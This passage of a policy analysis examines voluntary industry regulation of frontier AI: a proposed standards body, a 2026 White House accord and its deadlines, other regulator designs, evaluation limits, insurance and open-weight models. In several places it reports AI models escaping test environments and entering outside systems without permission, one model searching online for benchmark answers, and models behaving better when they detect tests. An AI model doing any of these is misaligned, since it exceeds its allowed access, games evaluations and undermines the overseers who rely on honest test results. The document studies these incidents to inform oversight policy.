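SAFA would support outside tests of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the developers' existing promises into specific practices. A promise to protect model weights from theft, for example, leaves open how many employees may copy them. A standard could set a limit and require a log of every access, which an auditor could check.

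SAFA would also set the qualifications for auditors. This could stop a developer from hiring an unqualified auditor who approves everything, but it would create a new conflict of interest, because the developers would run the body that approves their auditors. An auditor who gave a SAFA member a bad report might worry about losing SAFA's approval. Congress avoided this problem in accounting by having the SEC appoint the board that oversees auditors, so neither the audit firms nor their clients choose its members.

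Much would therefore depend on who runs SAFA. Li Jia lists several people whom the companies' working group has discussed for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the investment firm a16z.
- Arati Prabhakar directed the White House science office under President Biden.
- Condoleezza Rice is a former secretary of state.
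- David Friedberg is an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.
- Beth Barnes founded METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach.
- Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's AI testing centre.

The group had not contacted everyone on the list. The companies have approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), on the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界).

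A chief executive from outside the three companies would make SAFA more credible, though the companies would still provide most of its money if they follow Hassabis's plan. Experts without ties to the industry are hard to find, as Christiano's position shows. If he took the job, he would have links to a company under SAFA's rules, to the public body that tests that company's models, and to SAFA itself. Excluding everyone with such links would leave few people who know how to test these models.

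### What the founders have not settled

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources to keep up and want SAFA to add its own tests. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work or whose result would count if their results differed.

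CAISI's position is uncertain. In June, the White House issued an order on AI that gave CAISI no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson would not discuss the omission with Axios' *AI+ Government*. One commentator told Axios that AI developers had good reasons to raise alarms but also an economic incentive to advertise how capable their models were, and concluded that the government needed to be able to evaluate the models itself. Developers may also want to play down a danger that could delay a release. A public tester could catch either distortion, but only if it has enough staff and access and its superiors let it report unwelcome results.

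SAFA's reach is also unclear. Li Jia reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, so its founders could influence which of their competitors have to pay for an evaluation.

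Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 5 percent for one that earns $100 million. A low threshold for requiring evaluations would therefore hurt small developers the most, while a high one might leave a dangerous model untested. Because setting the threshold involves technical questions, it is hard for outsiders to tell a sensible threshold from one that protects the founders.

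Open-weight models present a similar difficulty. A standard might require developers to watch for misuse and cut off dangerous customers, but a company that has published its model's weights can't do this because the model runs on other people's computers. The rule would have a genuine safety purpose, but it would also shut out a group of rivals.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the plan. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, but the three companies have not said what SAFA could do to a developer that hid an incident or released a model after a failed test. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was sceptical of the idea and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry. The FMF already exists to develop common safety practices, so SAFA would be useful mainly if it could test models and act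 on the results.

### Who signed the September accord

While three companies planned SAFA, Zuckerberg, one of the main opponents of the White House's draft order, was working on the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation between him and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. The two sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

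President Trump and the companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. No European or Chinese developer signed.

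The industry's three projects now have overlapping but different members. The table uses the FMF's membership as of May 2026.

| Company | FMF member | Signed the accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
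| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | No |

Only three companies take part in SAFA, the FMF and the accord. If each group writes its own standard for reporting incidents, a company could choose the easiest one, or the groups could spend months reconciling their drafts.

### What the accord requires

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models must set up four layers of controls, according to the text that webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces at length:

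1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
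4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking reflects recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

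The four layers resemble the way US public companies check their accounts. The finance department has its own controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with rules that neither the auditor nor the company wrote, and a public board can inspect and fine the auditor.

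Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and the monitor catches half, an honest auditor could report that it works as intended. The chemical industry's certificates had much the same weakness.

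The fourth layer could be the most useful if a company's managers ignore warnings, because a safety team that reports to the board can take its concerns there. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the inspectors' appeal to the directors probably helped remove the company's leaders, although regulators had already shut the plant.

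Some directors are more independent than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard. Also, under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. The public would have to trust the directors' account of the findings, if they gave one.

Some of the promises were easy to make. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before. The accord may still make a difference at companies that had done less, and the requirement to bring in an outside auditor goes further than most of the 2023 pledges. If all six companies later have safety teams, researchers will need to check which of them already had one in September before attributing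 the teams to the accord.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the four layers, each company polices itself, with no right to inspect the others the way nuclear operators inspect one another.

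### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump suggested at the signing that about ten people would oversee the accord. By mid-October he had named four officials to lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had urged suspicion of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

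The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its vice-chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

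The task force's leaders warned developers that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that failed to give notice. The warning may still have some effect, because large technology companies have many other dealings with the government and would rather not offend it. But neither a company nor its rivals can plan around a penalty left to officials' discretion.

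On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
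| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The agreement is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

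The deadlines cover preparations more than results. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but it has no deadline for finishing an audit. It must also announce a plan for technical controls and write minimum standards for them, but it has no deadline for putting the controls fully in place. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will use. This order is odd, though it could work well if the auditor helps improve the standards. But the board committee is unlikely to have the results of a serious audit to discuss when it meets in January.

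The auditor's access under the contract will probably matter more than the contract's date, as METR's narrow inquiry into the Hugging Face breach showed.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the new controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. He also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the FMF. That would make the FMF's role more official, but the arrangement would be awkward if Nvidia and SpaceX have still not joined.

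### Other ways to design a regulator

SAFA and the accord both leave the most important decisions to the companies. Other designs give some of those decisions to a public agency.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | Each company | Its own team and an auditor it hires | Nobody | The company's board |
| SAFA | SAFA | Auditors that SAFA approves, and perhaps SAFA itself | Undecided | Nobody outside the industry, under the reported plan |
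| Self-regulator under a federal agency, like FINRA | The private body, with the agency's approval | The private body | The private body | The agency, then the courts |
| Competing private overseers | Overseers with a government licence | The overseer a developer chooses | The overseer, by withdrawing its certificate | The licensing agency |
| Public-interest board, like the one for auditors | The board, with an agency's approval | The board's inspectors | The board | The agency, then the courts |

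A self-regulator under a federal agency would best fit Hassabis's comparison with FINRA. The developers' engineers could draft the rules, and the agency could reject any that favoured the largest companies. A developer that thought its punishment unfair could appeal to someone other than its competitors. This arrangement has limits, since the Nasdaq dealers evaded competition for years before the SEC used its power to intervene.

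FINRA may also be a poor model for an industry with so few firms. It oversees about 3,200 brokerages, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or authority. If SAFA starts with three members and expels one, it loses a third of its membership and perhaps a third of its income. Each founder could weaken a rule by threatening to leave. A legal duty to belong would remove that threat, but three companies could still dominate the committees more easily than 3,200 could.

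Dean Ball, a policy analyst who went on to advise the Trump White House, proposed a different arrangement in April 2025. The government would license several private overseers, and each developer could choose one. A developer that met its overseer's standards and accepted regular audits would receive a certificate and protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or its overseer withdrew the certificate. The government could revoke the licence of an overseer that ignored violations.

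This gives developers a reason to join without forcing them to. Competition could also encourage overseers to find cheaper and better tests, whereas a single body might keep using outdated ones. But overseers would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. If nine developers shared three overseers equally, an overseer that lost one client would lose a third of its business. The government would need to recognise lax auditing before a disaster exposed it. The public would also give up some of its right to sue in exchange for the audits, which would be a bad bargain if the audits were weak.

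A board like the one that oversees US auditors would give developers the least control, because they would neither choose its members nor carry out its inspections. They would probably still have to provide it with expertise. The board would also be exposed to politics, since a president who opposed AI regulation could have its members replaced as quickly as the SEC replaced most of the audit board.

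Only Congress could give a FINRA-style body or a public board power over companies that don't want to join. As of early December, it had not enacted any of the several AI bills before it, including the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills.

### The case for starting with the industry

The main advantage of a voluntary scheme is that it can start at once. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, while the White House's draft order stalled and Congress made little progress before the November elections. New models appear every few months, so even a good rule may be out of date if it takes three years to arrive. Developers also know more than anyone else about how their systems fail and can pay for tests that a small public office could not afford.

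Supporters can fairly argue that even an unenforced standard may help when the realistic alternative for now is no common standard at all. Legislators could later learn from it which rules are practical, as lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union did from the companies' safety frameworks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

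These advantages are greatest for technical work, such as designing a test or an incident report form, and weaker for decisions that cost a company money. An engineer at OpenAI may know better than any official whether a model can break out of its test environment, but her employer loses more than the official does if she concludes that it can.

### The case against

Critics object most often to the lack of penalties. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Both objections are about incentives, and a well-designed test doesn't resolve them because a developer under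 pressure can still ignore the result.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so it has its own reasons to resist their standards. But his questions are the right ones to ask, because SAFA's three founders would decide which models it covers. SAFA could answer them in part by giving board seats to small developers, open-weight developers and the public, and by publishing the evidence behind its thresholds.

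The accord could also make a law less likely. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the accord as if the work were finished. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. The cigarette companies' advertising code of 1964 gave Congress a respectable reason to wait, and the accord could do the same even if some of its signatories sincerely want regulation.

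Public opinion gives politicians a reason to go further. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also have political influence. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. The gift shows why a regulator that answers only to the White House might not be independent enough of the companies it oversees, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI bought lenient treatment.

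## Which conditions for binding rules hold in frontier AI

Safety norms became binding in other industries when someone could detect a breach and take away something the offender needed. Browser makers could refuse a faulty certificate, and a nuclear utility that ignored INPO risked losing its insurance. Breaches are harder to detect in AI, and the companies best placed to punish a developer are often its investors.

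### Can outsiders tell a safe model from an unsafe one?

The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than the emissions from a factory chimney, because it depends on what the model would do for millions of users in situations that nobody has tried. Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, because a better prompt or more computing time may succeed where the first test failed.

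Recent models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will treat customers. Models can cheat on tests too. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

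Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A test that every model passes can't show which one is more dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

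Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons depend heavily on how fast its human testers were. If the testers were faster or slower than average by about as much as people normally differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at 20 hours could then have a true horizon of anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours, so a developer whose model measured just above the limit would have good grounds to dispute the result.

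Outsiders also depend on developers for access. Anthropic let METR see confidential information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

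Government testing has a different weakness. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets a classified standard for models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers for money, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

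Procedural rules avoid most of these problems, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran a required test, who had access to its model weights and how soon it reported an incident. Such rules are worth having, but the chemical industry's auditors could also check procedures, and their certificates had no discernible effect on emissions.

### Can standards keep up?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at that rate during some of the processes that other industries and the AI developers have used.

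| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From signing the September accord to its January 2027 deadline | 4 months | About 2-fold |
| Replacing the US policy on DNA screening | 18 months | 32-fold |
| Interval between INPO's visits to a nuclear plant | 2 years | About 100-fold |
| Average internet standard published by the IETF in 2020 | 1,170 days | About 1,600-fold |

The last figure is an illustration, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue for three more years. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the calculation, even though the horizons were uncertain.

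A long time horizon on a test may exaggerate what a model can do at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections.

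If Naam is right, rule-makers have more time than METR's trend suggests. But this is less reassuring for hacking, where a model can easily check whether an attack worked, than for work that requires judgement. There is also some evidence that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

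Some rules go out of date faster than others. A duty to report within three days that a model has escaped its test environment could stay useful for years, while a list of test questions might last only months. A consortium could keep the duties fixed and let a small expert staff update the tests, much as DNA suppliers can add sequences to their databases without renegotiating their protocol. This would give the staff a good deal of power, since in the boiler case two people shut out a competitor just by interpreting an existing rule.

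### Who could act as a gatekeeper

Cloud companies look like the most powerful candidates for enforcing binding rules. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of this computing capacity from cloud companies. A developer that lost its cloud service might have to stop serving its own customers the same day. *Beyond Training* describes proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, record their activity and help enforce safety rules.

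But the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models, and all three have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If Microsoft cut Anthropic off over a safety breach, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. If it cut off a developer it had no stake in, people would suspect it of trying to hurt a rival. Google, Meta and SpaceX also run their own data centres, so they could keep training models without an outside cloud company.

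Monitoring how customers use a finished model would be harder than monitoring a training run. A training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, whereas a popular model receives a constant stream of small requests, many of them from other software. Inspecting these requests also intrudes on users' privacy. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of the 20 monitoring and enforcement methods it reviews build on technology already in commercial use, but none of them is adequate when the operator is a capable state.

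Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, could refuse to sell to a developer that broke the rules. But it is no more neutral than the cloud companies, since it has invested in several leading developers and publishes its own models. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, is closer to a neutral gatekeeper because it doesn't develop frontier models, but its direct customers are mostly chip designers. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC can take back chips it has already sold, so threatening to withhold future chips would do little to stop an imminent dangerous release.

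Governments have used export controls on chips to restrain developers. Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, even a US government ban did not keep the chips from one of the strongest Chinese developers.

Large business customers are more independent, and they already impose some conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that a developer practically needs general liability and cyber insurance before big companies will deal with it. A bank could also require its AI supplier to pass an audit, but it would probably care much more about risks to itself, such as leaked customer data, than about whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Developers also sell to so many customers that one bank's refusal to buy would hardly matter, and several banks refusing together could face an antitrust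 claim.

A government is a larger buyer with a duty to protect the public, and it can write conditions into its contracts. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order shows that officials can set conditions quickly, and that those conditions will reflect the priorities of whoever is in office. A government in a hurry to use AI might demand fewer safeguards.

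The money at stake is also limited. That same month, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, when OpenAI was already earning about $10 billion a year. Early access to models may give officials more influence than purchases do. The June 2026 order lets the government request access to the most capable models up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive them, but developers take part voluntarily.

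### Insurance as a way to compel membership

An insurer loses money when its customers cause accidents, so it has a better reason than an investor to be strict. The usual objection is that insured firms may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance still reduces harm if the insurer does enough to prevent losses. An insurer can do this by charging careless firms more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research.

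According to the article, insurance has the greatest potential for catastrophes that hurt people other than a developer's customers. Customers can stop using an unreliable chatbot, but the victims of an attack on a power grid have no such option. Developers also underinvest in safety research because their competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit no matter which of them used the research.

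This kind of insurance hardly exists. Developers' current policies probably cover most everyday mistakes but almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. The article estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Insurers willing to take on such a new risk might charge more than 10 percent of the cover, or over $2 billion for the full amount. At typical rates for cyber insurance, the same cover would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

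Few developers would pay that much voluntarily, so the article proposes a legal requirement but warns against making it too broad. If the law made thousands of AI companies buy, say, $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would probably compete on price and wait to see what losses occurred. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so no outsider would examine them.

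The article favors an insurance requirement that applies only to a few major developers, covers only catastrophic risks, and doesn't let developers insure themselves through a subsidiary. This would encourage them to form a mutual insurer like the one nuclear utilities have. Every member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would want the others inspected, and their engineers would know what to look for. A developer expelled from the mutual could not legally operate until it found other cover.

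The objection about price is serious. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the article, markets and governments did not foresee these events either, and insurers price a danger much better once they start thinking about it. Such forethought helps with the AI disasters people already discuss, such as attacks on infrastructure, but not with one that nobody has imagined.

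A mutual might also keep standards low. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company against the rest of its industry. If the mutual paid for research that showed how to make models safer, courts might then expect every member to use it, and the mutual would pay more claims. The article therefore predicts that such an insurer would bring careless members up to the usual standard without raising that standard. It suggests strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

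Insurance cover of $20 billion adds little financial discipline for companies such as Google, which own assets worth hundreds of billions and could pay for the damage themselves. It would make more difference to a small developer that would otherwise go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. No insurance policy can compensate anyone for human extinction, but the article suggests that precautions against insurable disasters might also make uninsurable ones less likely. This is plausible if both begin with similar failures of control.

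Cristian Trout, who wrote the proposal, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from compulsory insurance but did not fund the research. The proposal also depends on Congress, and lawmakers who won't create a regulator may not require insurance either. If they did, developers could cite the requirement as an argument against other regulation.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

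A rule agreed among US developers would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading US one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

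Other measures give similar or somewhat larger gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's tasks. For hacking, Epoch AI researcher Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai leading the open-weight models. The gap varies by task, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one coding test. All these comparisons use released models, so the leading developers may be further ahead with models they haven't released.

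If US developers agreed to withhold a dangerous ability for a year, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability well before the year ended. The delay could be longer than the current lag between US models and downloadable ones suggests, because some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of US models and would have less to copy. Even a few months could be valuable, because software companies could use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had an equally capable model.

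Rules for open-weight models have to work before release, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An industry forum can reach some of the companies that release these models, such as Amazon, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. However, SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out many open-weight developers.

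Although Moonshot belongs to none of the US forums, it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model in October 2026. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports.

Moonshot also trained a similar version without the precautions, so we can see what difference they made. Studies of voluntary programmes usually lack this comparison.

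| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro without the precautions | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The precautions reduced the released model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, by about a sixth. That is a real sacrifice, but the model is still far better at hacking than K3. Someone who wants a more capable model can use DeepSeek's, just as a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another.

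Moonshot may also have been thinking about regulation. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The White House was also pressuring the company. Whatever its motive, Moonshot showed that a developer can take a costly precaution without joining a consortium. China's government may be better placed than a group of US firms to make such precautions compulsory in China.

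### How much past industries can tell us about AI

There are only a few industries to learn from, and the evidence about most of them is limited. The chemical industry is the only one where researchers could compare thousands of plants inside and outside a programme.

Failed consortia are also easy to overlook. The DNA suppliers' first consortium relied on volunteers and faded away, and others may have collapsed leaving little or no record. Researchers probably write mostly about the bodies that succeeded, so they may credit good design for success that came from circumstances, such as an unusually frightening accident.

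It also takes years to judge whether an industry's rules have succeeded. In 1987, when the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was shut down and its operators were in disgrace, an observer might have called INPO a failure. King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care used data up to 1996, eight years after the US programme began. AI developers can't wait that long to find out whether their rules work.

Most of these industries also had accidents frequent and limited enough to learn from. Chemical plants had hundreds of serious accidents, and airlines can study thousands of near misses. AI has produced some comparable incidents, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026. But nobody can study a series of AI-assisted pandemics to see which precautions work, and the first one might do more harm than all the accidents at those chemical plants.

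Some people conclude that AI is too different from nuclear reactors for the comparison to be useful. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and it can be copied over the internet. AI abilities can also double every few months. Rules that worked for reactors may therefore fail for AI even if developers adopt them unchanged.

The comparison between AI and earlier industries is mainly about companies, whatever they make. Like a chemical company, an AI developer can save money by skipping a precaution while its competitors pay for theirs, and it would rather choose its own auditor. Most of the differences between AI and those industries make breaches harder to detect or outsiders harder to reach, which is reason to expect voluntary rules to do worse in AI than they did elsewhere.

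But frontier AI would be easier to inspect in a few ways. It has only a handful of leading developers, so inspectors would have far fewer companies to cover than FINRA does. Computers can record nearly everything a model does inside a company, while a chemical plant could not record its workers so completely. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers have asked for the means to slow development, so an inspector would probably find people willing to talk.
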